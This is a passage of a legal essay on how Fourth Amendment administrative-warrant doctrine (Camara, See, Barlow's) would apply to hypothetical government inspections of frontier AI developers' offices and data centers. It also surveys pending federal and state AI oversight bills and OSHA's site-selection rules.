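# Administrative Warrants for Inspecting AI Facilities in the United States

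## AI inspections and the Fourth Amendment

An administrative inspection warrant is a judge's order that lets officials enter private premises to check whether the occupant complies with civil or regulatory rules. Housing, fire and workplace safety inspectors seek these warrants when an owner refuses them entry. The Supreme Court set the rules for them in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) and *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), and applied those rules to workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). Under these cases, a judge can issue the warrant without evidence that the particular site has broken a rule.

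No federal agency has general power to enter AI companies' premises and check the safety of their models, though several bills before Congress would regulate those companies. Any account of AI inspections therefore has to rely on analogies to other industries. The three leading cases concerned an apartment, a warehouse, and an electrical and plumbing contractor.

Suppose Congress had created an AI inspectorate. Without a tip or complaint, two of its inspectors visit the office of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Two more visit a data center where the company rents several halls of servers. Both pairs show identification and ask to come in. At the office, the company's lawyer refuses by phone. At the data center, which belongs to another firm, the site manager says he has no authority to open the tenant's halls. The inspectors now have to ask a judge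 for a warrant, and they need to know what to tell the judge to get one.

### What the inspectors would look for, and where

An inspection checklist would probably cover four subjects. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now in the U.S. House of Representatives, touches on all of them.

Inspectors would want to know who can reach a model's weights and what would stop an outsider or a disloyal employee from copying them. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns input into output, so a thief who copies them has, in effect, the model. Inspectors would also want training records, because legal duties often begin at a threshold of computing power. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. From the developer's own safety tests, inspectors would want evidence on whether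 a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control. They would also want to know how the developer uses its models internally, because it may run a model on its own research for months before any customer sees it, and an inspector who looked only at released products would miss that period.

The office has the staff, written policies, test reports and the terminals they use to log in to machines elsewhere. An inspector there can interview the engineer who approved a test result. The data center has the processors, storage drives, cabling, locks and cameras. An inspector there can see whether a door is secure and count the machines behind it, but cannot tell by looking which model they are running.

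An inspector who knows the number of chips and the length of a training run can calculate the most computing power that could have gone into a model and compare it with the training records at the office. For example, a cluster of 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs 10^19 operations a second and reaches the FRONTIER Act's threshold after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The chip count alone proves little, since a company can split its training across sites or use the same chips to serve customers.

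The second site, the data center, is more complicated because the developer may not own it. Some developers own their data centers, some rent halls and install their own machines, and some buy computing time from a cloud provider whose staff run everything. A landlord generally cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home, and courts would probably reason the same way about a locked hall that only the tenant controls. It is much less clear whether a cloud provider could consent to a search when it controls access and the developer has no space of its own. Other customers' machines may also be in the building, and a warrant aimed at one company does not authorize a search of another's property.

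Legislators do not agree on what counts as an AI data center either. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's note on two bills by Senator Mark Warner, describes two definitions in one of them, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054). The bill's disclosure rules would cover any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, regardless of use. Its tax rules would cover an "AI data center", which must have at least one graphics processor and devote at least 20 percent of its use to AI, but the bill does not specify how to calculate that share. The choice of definition would determine which facilities an inspectorate could seek a warrant to inspect. A power threshold is easy to verify from outside, but it covers many buildings that have nothing to do with frontier models.

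### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause supported by oath. The warrant must also describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized, which lawyers call the particularity requirement. The amendment binds federal officials directly and state and local officials through the Fourteenth Amendment. It does not restrict private persons acting on their own.

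Under the Fourth Amendment, officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on protected property to find something out, or when they invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The second test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). The inspectors in the example could stand in the developer's lobby like any other visitor without conducting a search. Once they pass the badge reader against the company's wishes, they are searching, even if they only look.

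A warrant requires a judge with no stake in the investigation to read a sworn application and decide, before officials enter, whether the intrusion is justified. In a criminal case, the application must show ordinary probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. Inspectors on a routine safety visit could not meet that standard, because they don't suspect anyone of wrongdoing. Requiring it would make routine inspections of unwilling companies impossible, so the Court accepts a less demanding showing for administrative inspections.

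Businesses have this protection as well as households. The Court held as early as *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation can object to an unreasonable search, and *See* extended the warrant rule to the parts of commercial premises that are closed to the public. The protection is weaker for businesses, which routinely deal with regulators, and the Court has said in several later cases that an owner of commercial property can expect less privacy than a householder. It still matters to a frontier developer, whose weights and training methods are trade secrets that may be worth more than the building. A company that objects to an inspection asserts its own right, not the rights of its employees or of the users whose data is on its servers.

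Inspectors do not need a warrant if the company consents, but they must stay within the limits of that consent. An emergency can also justify entry without a warrant. A long history of close regulation in an industry can do the same for some inspections, though it is doubtful that AI development has anything like that history.

### Warrants that officers sign themselves

In news reports about immigration, "administrative warrant" means a different document. An immigration officer signs Form I-200 to authorize the arrest of someone the government believes it can deport, and Form I-205 to carry out a removal order. No judge reviews either form. Courts have generally treated these forms as authority to arrest the person named, but not to enter a home or the private part of a business without consent.

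An administrative inspection warrant comes from a judge or magistrate, names a place instead of a person, and authorizes entry. If Congress let the head of an AI inspectorate sign the inspectorate's own entry orders, they would resemble the administrative warrants that immigration officials sign themselves, and a company that refused entry would have a strong argument that no neutral decision-maker had approved the search.

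### Powers in force and powers proposed

A government that wants to know what happens inside an AI company has roughly four options. It can require the company to report, hand over its model, or hire a private auditor, or it can send officials to enter and inspect the company's facilities. Only entry by officials normally requires an administrative inspection warrant. The other three options can raise different Fourth Amendment questions, since an official demand for papers must be reasonable in scope and an order to surrender property may amount to a seizure.

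The federal government's current program relies on consent, so a company can decline to take part without breaking any rule. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in early June 2026, invites developers to submit covered models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to King & Spalding.

Older statutes offer some compulsory tools. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* puts the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilization, first among them. Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Biden administration apparently relied on it to require reports from AI developers under an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The section also mentions inspection of premises and property, which makes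 it the nearest thing to an existing federal power of entry. However, it is a poor foundation for an inspection program. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey defense-related industries, and the Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. A statute that authorizes inspection also does not by itself excuse officials from getting a warrant, as the Supreme Court held about workplace safety inspections in *Barlow's*.

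States have gone further than Congress in imposing duties on AI developers, but not in sending inspectors. *United States*, Tam's survey of these new obligations, describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut requires only internal reporting channels and whistleblower protections. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the California, New York and Illinois laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and neither paper's description mentions entry by officials.

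Among the federal bills, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed. Its duties rise with the size of the developer:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. It would publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would write and follow a public safety framework, register with the department, and hire an outside auditor every year.
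- A very large frontier developer has revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It would also retain a licensed private verifier for continuous assessment.

The auditors and verifiers would have a right to access records, staff and systems, and a developer could insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises. Officials would get the results, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time and ask for a verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. But no clause in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July would let an official enter a developer's premises.

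The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even before the public knew the model existed. But the Secretary could not send anyone to check whether the developer had stopped. To enforce the order, the Attorney General would have to use evidence from reports, verifiers or insiders to persuade a federal court that the developer had violated it or was about to.

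The Secure AI Act (S.5061), the other Warner bill in King & Spalding's note, would require providers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. They would have to make available the weights, configuration files and software needed to run the model, but would not need the agency's approval to release it. Providers that failed to give access could face penalties of at least $100,000 a day, after notice and seven days to comply. This would be more intrusive than a visit in one respect, because the government would hold the working model. But the government would learn little from the model about locks, staff access or internal use.

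The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further in requiring developers to hand over information. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test every model above 10^26 operations, and developers would have to supply code, training data, weights and architectural details on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would also draft proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware use and cloud deployments, which is the only part of the plan that comes close to overseeing the data center itself.

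The table sorts the measures by type of access. For S.5061 and S.2938 it follows the accounts by King & Spalding and Biometric Update.

| Measure | Reporting | Delivery of a model | Private audit | Entry by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | No duty described | Voluntary | None described | None described |
| State frontier laws (California in force, others phased in) | Safety frameworks, incidents | None described | Illinois, from 2028 | None described |
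| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill) | Frameworks, model reports, incidents, registration | None | Yearly audit; continuous verification for the largest developers | None |
| Secure AI Act, S.5061 (bill) | Public registry of models | Compulsory, 21 days before release | None described | None described |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S.2938 | Technical materials on request | Compulsory for testing | Third-party assessment where feasible | None described |

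### Congress at the end of 2026

Tam notes that none of the federal bills had become law by late November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan on July 23, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. But Democrats won both chambers in the November election, and Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

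One of Trahan's changes directly affects inspections. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The auditing clause covers assessment of a developer's compliance by any "person, other than its developer", including any requirement to open up weights or source code for that assessment. A state law that sent state inspectors into AI offices might well fall under the clause, depending on whether a court counted a state agency as a "person". On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade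 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of that month. If the change holds, the first AI inspectorate with a power of entry could be a state agency.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. On the same day as Trahan's summary, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs outlined a rival plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft relies on registered outside evaluators and would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge before halting a model. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, according to Common Dreams'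 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on federal bank and nuclear oversight.

These last ideas come closest to official inspection, and they may be where the Fourth Amendment first becomes a practical problem for AI legislation. Inviting an evaluator raises no difficulty, but requiring a company to admit a federal examiner every working day raises a considerable one. It is hard to guess how soon Congress will have to face this problem. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

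### The legal literature

Legal scholars have written little on the subject. The closest thing to a constitutional survey, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), examines the litigation risks of two policies: government approval before a developer may train or release a model, and secrecy rules for dangerous AI research. It covers the First Amendment, administrative law, and due process and equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment, but has no separate part on the Fourth Amendment. That is a little surprising, because its templates for AI approval are the Federal Aviation Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which all inspect the businesses they regulate. The Institute for Law & AI memo examines which existing statutes could support oversight, but expressly leaves out any estimate of how court challenges to their use would end.

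Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and this conclusion still applies to inspections. It doesn't affect whether an entry is a search, since a server room is private whether or not its contents count as speech, but it could affect how the warrant should be worded. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), which concerned a police search of a student newspaper, the Supreme Court told judges to apply the warrant requirements with particular exactness when the First Amendment may protect the materials sought. A developer could cite that case against a warrant for "all source code", but would have a weaker argument against one that named the access logs for a single set of weights.

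## The warrant rule in Camara, See and Barlow's

The inspectors at the developer's office and the data center need a warrant from a judge because of a rule that the Supreme Court adopted in 1967. In 1959, the Court had reached the opposite result by a single vote.

In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a $20 fine against a man who refused to let a Baltimore health inspector into his basement without a warrant. The inspector was tracing rats that another resident had found in her basement, and he had discovered roughly half a ton of rodent droppings, straw and trash behind Frank's dilapidated house. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, thought the intrusion was slight because the inspector wanted the owner to clean up a nuisance, was not collecting evidence for a prosecution, and had no power to force his way in. Frankfurter also noted that Baltimore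 had run inspections under much the same ordinance since 1801.

Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, proposed a compromise in which health officials would need a warrant but would not have to show a judge the same kind of proof as the police. In some cases, the time since the last inspection might be enough. Frankfurter called this a "synthetic search warrant" and answered that if the Constitution requires a warrant, judges cannot loosen the conditions for issuing it. The Court adopted Douglas's compromise in 1967, and dissenters raised Frankfurter's objection again that year and in 1978.

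### Camara and the refused housing inspection

On November 6, 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector made a routine annual visit to an apartment building. The manager told him the ground-floor tenant, Camara, was living in the back of his unit, and the inspector believed the building's permit did not allow anyone to live on that floor. Camara refused to let him in without a warrant. He refused again two days later, ignored an order to appear at the district attorney's office, and on November 22 turned away two inspectors who told him the housing code gave them a right to enter. Refusal was a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in jail. After his arrest in December, Camara asked the California courts to stop the prosecution. He appealed when they declined.

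In the Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), six justices held that the city could not convict Camara for insisting on a warrant. They overruled *Frank* to the extent that it had allowed home inspections without one. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, agreed that a housing inspection is less hostile than a police search, but he thought it strange to protect people fully only when the police suspect them of a crime. He also doubted Frankfurter's distinction in *Frank* between civil inspections and criminal searches, because cities enforced their housing codes through criminal penalties and Camara was facing a criminal charge.

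White's main concern was the discretion of the inspector at the door. An occupant in Camara's position could not tell whether enforcing the code required inspecting his home, how far the inspector was allowed to search, or whether the inspector had any authority to be there. He could find out only by refusing and risking a conviction. A judge could check all three points without reconsidering the city's decision to inspect the neighborhood.

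San Francisco replied that the health and safety of whole cities depended on these inspections. White thought this did not settle whether officials could carry them out without a warrant. That depended partly on whether the burden of getting a warrant would defeat the purpose of the search, and he wrote that nobody had claimed inspection programs could not work under a reasonable warrant requirement. This was a little unfair to the city. It had warned in its brief, which Mulchay quotes in the 1968 law review comment *Camara and See*, that one department alone might need more than 21,000 warrants a year and that inspectors and courts could not handle so many.

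The Court then had to decide what would justify a warrant. Camara argued that an inspector should need probable cause to believe that the particular dwelling violated the code. White disagreed, and his reasoning, which began with the purpose of the search, has been the basis for administrative inspection warrants since. The interest in recovering stolen goods cannot justify searching an entire city, so the police need a reason to think the goods are in a particular home. A housing department, however, wants every building to meet minimum standards, including buildings whose owners don't know that anything is wrong, and experts agreed that only periodic inspection of all buildings could achieve that. Conditions in the area as a whole can therefore justify entering any one building.

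White then weighed the need for area inspections against the invasion of privacy, and gave three reasons for finding them reasonable:

- Courts and the public had accepted them for a long time.
- The public interest required cities to prevent dangerous conditions, and it was doubtful that any other method would find them. Faulty wiring, for example, is invisible from the street, and even the occupant may not notice it.
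- The invasion of privacy was relatively limited, because the inspections were not personal and did not aim to find evidence of crime.

All three are claims about housing inspections in the 1960s, and an AI inspectorate would have to make its own case on each.

White therefore concluded that a judge has probable cause to issue a warrant when a dwelling meets "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" for area inspections. Those standards could be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building, or the condition of the area, and did not have to depend on knowledge of conditions inside the particular dwelling.

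The Court could have decided the case more narrowly by holding only that Camara could demand a warrant, since the manager's remark had already given the city specific evidence against him. Douglas had made the same point about *Frank*, where the evidence for a warrant was in the back yard. The Court therefore adopted the relaxed standard in a case where the inspector already knew a good deal, although the standard matters most when officials know nothing about a site.

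White wrote that officials could still act without a warrant in an emergency, for example to seize spoiled food. Since most people consent to inspections, he said, officials should normally seek a warrant only after a refusal, unless a citizen has complained or there is some other good reason for immediate entry. He also saw no need to change what seemed to be the usual local policy of letting officials enter but not force their way in.

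### See and the locked warehouse

On the same day, the Court decided the case of a Seattle business owner who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse. The inspection was part of a routine citywide canvass, and nobody suspected a violation. The city's fire code let the fire chief enter all buildings except the interiors of dwellings "as often as may be necessary". A court convicted the owner and gave him a suspended fine of $100.

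In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the same six justices reversed a conviction that the Washington Supreme Court had upheld partly because it thought businesses had a weaker claim to protection than homes. White wrote that a business owner, like a householder, has a right to be free from unreasonable official entry, and that this right is in danger if an inspector alone can decide to enter and enforce that decision.

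White supported this with a comparison to administrative subpoenas, which are orders from an agency to hand over records. An agency can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but the demand must be limited in scope, relevant to a lawful purpose and specific about what it covers. The company can also have a court review the demand before it faces any penalty for refusing. White saw no reason why an agency should face fewer limits when inspecting a building than when demanding records. He called these limits "rather minimal", and critics later seized on the phrase.

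*See* protects the parts of commercial premises that are closed to the public, which at a frontier developer's office would include every area that requires a badge to enter. But Justice White accepted that officials might reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. He left open whether they could get a warrant before asking for entry, because surprise may be crucial to some business inspections.

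White also said that the Court was not questioning licensing programs that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale. Courts would judge challenges to them case by case. Congress might rely on that passage if it ever required government approval before a developer could release a model. However, these inspections come before operation or sale, and it is not obvious that the passage would cover an inspection while a developer was already using an unreleased model internally.

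### Barlow's and the workplace inspector

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 tested the rule on a much larger scale because it covered almost every kind of business across the country. Section 8(a) authorized Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspectors to enter workplaces "without delay and at reasonable times" and did not mention a warrant.

On the morning of September 11, 1975, an OSHA inspector walked into the customer area of Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. He showed his credentials to Bill Barlow, the president and general manager, and asked to search the working areas. Barlow asked whether anyone had complained about his company, and the inspector said no, it had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked whether the inspector had a warrant, and when he said he did not, Barlow refused to let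 him past the public area.

Three months later the Secretary of Labor got a federal court order requiring Barlow to admit the inspector. Barlow refused again and sued to stop OSHA's warrantless searches. A three-judge court ruled for him, and in May 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court did too, by a vote of five to three in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.*, with Justice William Brennan not participating. White again wrote the opinion, and Justice Potter Stewart, who had dissented in *Camara* and *See*, joined it.

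White began with the American colonists' hatred of general warrants, which let officers search without evidence of any particular offense. Merchants were affected most, because customs officers used these warrants to look for smuggled goods. White thought it untenable that the Fourth Amendment, given this history, would not protect businesses. He also rejected the government's claim that all interstate businesses belonged with closely regulated industries such as liquor and firearms, where inspectors sometimes need no warrant, because that would turn an exception into the rule.

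The government also argued that Barlow's own employees worked in the areas he wanted to close. White answered that the government could use what employees chose to report, but that an inspector without a warrant "stands in no better position than a member of the public". By the same reasoning, an engineer at an AI company could tell an inspectorate about a missing safety test, but the inspectorate could not enter the building without a warrant just because hundreds of engineers work there.

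The Secretary's strongest arguments against requiring warrants were the loss of surprise and the added workload. Some workplace hazards are structural, but others can disappear within minutes, so an employer who sends an inspector away to get a warrant gains time to hide them. If OSHA avoided this by getting warrants in advance, the extra work would strain both the agency and the courts.

White did not think either problem was serious. He expected most employers to consent, and the Secretary had shown no widespread pattern of refusals. OSHA's own regulations already told inspectors to leave if an employer objected and to report the refusal, so that their superiors could seek a court order if necessary. Barlow had received far more warning than a warrant would have given him, because the order in his case came after a hearing at which he could argue. If surprise mattered, the agency could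 get a warrant ex parte (without notice to the employer) and return unannounced. White conceded in a footnote that the ruling might encourage more employers to refuse, but said the Court would have to wait for evidence.

The risk of concealment did not excuse OSHA from getting a warrant, and it probably would not excuse an AI inspectorate either, even though a developer could change access permissions or delete logs in far less time than a factory needs to repair a guard rail. If the inspectorate repeated the Secretary's argument, a court would probably give the same answer, that it can apply for a warrant ex parte.

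White then set out two routes to a warrant, neither of which requires probable cause in the criminal sense. An agency can present specific evidence of an existing violation at the site, or it can show, under the *Camara* test, that reasonable legislative or administrative standards for conducting an inspection are satisfied at that particular establishment. For the second route, OSHA could rely on a general administrative plan "derived from neutral sources". White's examples of such sources were the spread of employees across types of industry in a given area and the desired frequency of searches.

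The order OSHA had obtained against Barlow probably would not have met this test. In its application, the agency stated that the visit was part of an inspection program, but it did not describe the program or give facts showing why Barlow's company fell within it. OSHA explained in its Supreme Court brief that it chose sites by each industry's accident record and the number of workers exposed, but it had not told this to the judge who issued the order. The Court pointed out the omission but did not rule on whether the order could count as a warrant, because the government had chosen not to rely on it.

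The Secretary warned that a ruling for Barlow would also undermine the inspection powers in many other statutes. White replied that the Court was deciding only about OSHA, because whether a warrantless search is reasonable depends on "the specific enforcement needs and privacy guarantees of each statute". Some of the other statutes covered a single industry that might already be closely regulated. Under others, such as the Clean Air Act, officials already went to a federal court when an owner refused entry.

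A law that created an AI inspectorate would get the same separate examination. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978), a comment on the decision, explains why this may not help the government much. OSHA had an enormous number of workplaces to inspect, so a warrant requirement would burden it more than it would burden other agencies, and many of the hazards it looked for were easy to correct or hide at short notice. If OSHA could not justify warrantless entry, an agency with fewer sites would find it harder still. There are only a few frontier developers. An agency that inspected them and their data centers would probably need dozens of warrants a year at most, even if every company refused entry, so it could hardly argue that obtaining them was too burdensome.

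Several environmental statutes fined owners up to $25,000 for refusing entry. The same comment argued that after *Barlow's* the government could not use such fines against owners who were only asking for a warrant. A law that fined an AI developer for each day it turned away inspectors who had no warrant would face the same objection.

### Whether the relaxed warrant protects anyone

Justice Tom Clark, joined by Justices John Harlan and Stewart, objected to the compromise in a single dissent covering both 1967 cases. He would have kept *Frank*. He argued that if officials could get a warrant for any building in an area due for inspection, the warrants would be identical except for the street number. He predicted that cities would print them in pads of a thousand and that willing magistrates would routinely sign them. He correctly noted that White's three reasons for relaxing the standard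 were the same ones Frankfurter had given for requiring no warrant.

Clark also expected refusals to multiply. In San Francisco, where the law had required people to admit inspectors, fewer than ten had refused in a year. But in Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants refused in 2,540 of 16,171 cases, or about one in six. Portland's inspectors found 4,515 hazards in the homes they entered. Clark calculated that, at the same rate, there were about 840 more in the homes they could not enter.

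The Portland figures are a better argument against a purely voluntary system than against warrants, since under White's rule an inspector who is refused can return with a warrant. Mulchay estimated how many applications the courts might face. The briefs in the two cases listed almost 1.5 million inspections in eight cities. If 15 percent of occupants refused, as they did in voluntary programs in Portland and San Francisco, magistrates would receive 225,000 applications, and even a one percent refusal rate would produce 15,000. Detroit's courts had issued 29 criminal search warrants in 1956-57. Mulchay admitted that his numbers were speculation, and pointed out that many people will let an inspector in if he can threaten to return with a warrant. But if the volume were high, judges would have no time to review the applications before signing them.

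Justice John Paul Stevens made the most complete case against the relaxed warrant in his *Barlow's* dissent, which Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist joined. He argued partly from the text of the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches in one clause and warrants without probable cause in another. He wrote that the Framers feared sweeping warrants more than searches without warrants, so it made no sense to create a warrant with a diluted standard to satisfy them. He would have asked only whether the inspections were reasonable, and he thought Congress had soundly judged that they were.

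He also argued that other safeguards already served each purpose of such a warrant. To show that they were genuine, inspectors carried photo credentials, which employers could verify by phone. The statute and regulations defined the limits of the search, and the warrant only repeated them. To keep an inspector from harassing a particular company, OSHA's procedure required him to report a refusal to his superiors and seek a court order. An inspector willing to lie to a judge to get a warrant would also be willing to lie to get that order.

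Stevens also thought White's account of the burden was inconsistent. White relied on most employers to consent, but Stevens argued that the right to refuse would lead more of them to refuse. OSHA might then have to get a warrant before every visit, and the burden would no longer be small.

White replied that a power to search without a warrant gives officials, especially those in the field, "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. Under a warrant procedure, someone outside the agency checks that the inspection is reasonable, is authorized by statute and follows a plan with specific neutral criteria. The owner also learns from the warrant what the inspector may look at and where the search must stop.

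The Pocatello order gives some support to both sides. As Clark had predicted, a federal court held a hearing and approved the inspection without being told how OSHA had picked the company. The order was hardly narrower than the statute. It covered all "pertinent" conditions and equipment, along with any records, files and papers that bore on safety, so Stevens could fairly say that Barlow would have learned little from it. But the Supreme Court could notice that the plan was missing only because the agency had to put its reasons in writing, which it would not have had to do for an inspection under section 8(a) alone.

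The protection a relaxed warrant offers therefore depends on the quality of the plan behind it and the judge's willingness to read that plan. It can help a company that suspects an official has singled it out, such as an AI developer that has just criticized the agency in public, because the agency has to show a judge that its written criteria led to that address. It does not help a company that wants to avoid inspection altogether.

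The opinions do not settle how closely the judge should review an agency's request for a warrant. Mulchay quotes Wayne LaFave, a leading scholar of search and seizure, who asked in 1967 whether the magistrate is supposed to decide if yearly inspections are wise or if a neighborhood plan is sound. White wrote in *Camara* that a judge need not reassess the agency's decision to canvass an area, but he also wrote that someone must weigh the need for the inspection. Mulchay proposed that the judge ask whether there is a reasonable standard for the search and whether the agency is applying it reasonably to this site. This test fits the language of *Barlow's*, decided ten years later, quite well. Under it, a plan that the agency does not disclose would not help its case for a warrant.

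Mulchay still thought the Court had chosen the wrong safeguard. An occupant who wants to contest an ex parte warrant has to refuse entry and risk a penalty for contempt, so the occupant still faces the risk that troubled White in *Camara*, only at a later stage. Mulchay would have allowed inspections without a warrant but given householders advance notice and, if they refused entry, a hearing before any penalty. For businesses, he would have let inspectors skip the notice and the hearing if they could show a need for surprise. Frontier developers might well prefer this system because they have lawyers who would make good use of a hearing, but an inspectorate worried about deleted logs would not.

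Legal scholars kept returning to the textual objection. Stern (1993), in *Warrants Without Probable Cause*, cites Craig Bradley's remark that *Camara* "did, in effect, amend the Constitution", and notes that probable cause elsewhere generally means suspicion of a specific person, place or thing. Stern distinguishes offensive and defensive uses of warrants issued without that kind of suspicion. In an offensive use, the warrant authorizes a search that officials would otherwise have too little evidence to make. In a defensive use, the search is already reasonable on the lower showing, and the warrant only controls the inspecting official's discretion. This distinction answers part of Stevens's complaint. If routine inspections are reasonable without a warrant, as Stevens believed, requiring one adds a check on the government without reducing the owner's protection.

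Under *Camara*, probable cause depends on whether the search is reasonable, which a judge decides by weighing public need against privacy. An AI inspectorate could claim a very large public need, such as preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The danger is that a judge who accepted this claim might approve a much more intrusive search than a walk through an apartment, on no more evidence about the site than the housing inspectors had. The three reasons in *Camara* are supposed to prevent this, because one of them is that the inspections invade privacy only to a relatively limited degree, but the Court did not specify how limited the invasion has to be. Stevens thought OSHA's inspections were tolerable partly because nobody had suggested that the work or equipment at Barlow's had any special claim to confidentiality, so a facility that stores model weights would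 be a harder case even for a judge who shared his view.

In *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987), which concerned the search of a probationer's home, a majority of the Court came close to Frankfurter's old position. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution does not allow a judicial warrant on less than probable cause. White, who had written *Camara* and *Barlow's*, joined him. Scalia made an exception for administrative searches, where he said probable cause requires only reasonableness. Stern argues that Scalia's reading of the text still calls the legitimacy of *Camara* into question, because judges also issue the relaxed warrants that *Camara* allows.

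Scalia also distinguished judicial warrants from administrative ones, which he said executive officials can issue too. Clark had suggested something similar in 1967, when he wrote that with a standard this low, the agency might as well sign the warrants itself. The Court did not rule on the idea in *Camara* or *See*, but in *Barlow's* White described the warrant as an assurance from a neutral officer, which counts against letting agencies issue their own. Mulchay expected the Court to require a warrant from a judge whenever officials physically enter a building.

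The Supreme Court has not overruled any of the three decisions, so a trial judge who received an application from an AI inspectorate would have to follow them. A developer that wanted to challenge the relaxed standard itself would have to take its case to the Supreme Court. It might not want the Court to adopt Stevens's position, because he would have let the inspectors in without a warrant.

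## How OSHA chooses workplaces under a neutral plan

Under *Barlow's*, OSHA can get a warrant for a routine inspection by showing a judge that it chose the site under a neutral plan. The agency now has detailed rules on who may add a workplace to an inspection list, who may remove one, and the order in which inspectors must work through the list. An AI inspectorate would need rules that serve the same purpose, and OSHA's show that it takes many steps to get from a national policy to a warrant application for a particular workplace.

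OSHA calls these routine visits programmed inspections, and it normally gives them lower priority than visits that follow a death, a complaint or a referral. It chooses the sites in two main ways. Site-Specific Targeting is based on each workplace's own injury record, while emphasis programs cover industries where a particular hazard, such as amputations, is common.

### Site-Specific Targeting

OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) is a directive that took effect on May 20, 2025 and runs for two years. It covers workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees. OSHA selects them using Form 300A, the yearly summary of injuries and illnesses that many employers must submit.

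The key figure is the DART rate, which counts cases where a worker had to take days away, work under restrictions or transfer to another job. To compare workplaces of different sizes, OSHA multiplies the number of cases by 200,000, about the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, and divides by the total hours worked. For example, a metal-stamping plant in Ohio whose 80 employees worked 160,000 hours in 2023 and had six such cases would have a DART rate of 7.5.

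OSHA draws up four lists:

- High-rate workplaces had an elevated DART rate in 2023.
- Upward-trending workplaces had a rate at least twice the private-sector average in 2022, and their rate rose each year from 2021 to 2023.
- Low-rate workplaces are a random sample of those that reported few injuries in 2023.
- Non-responders are a random sample of those that failed to submit the 2023 form.

OSHA uses the first two lists to find dangerous workplaces. The other two protect the reporting system, because without them an employer could avoid inspection by reporting false numbers or none at all.

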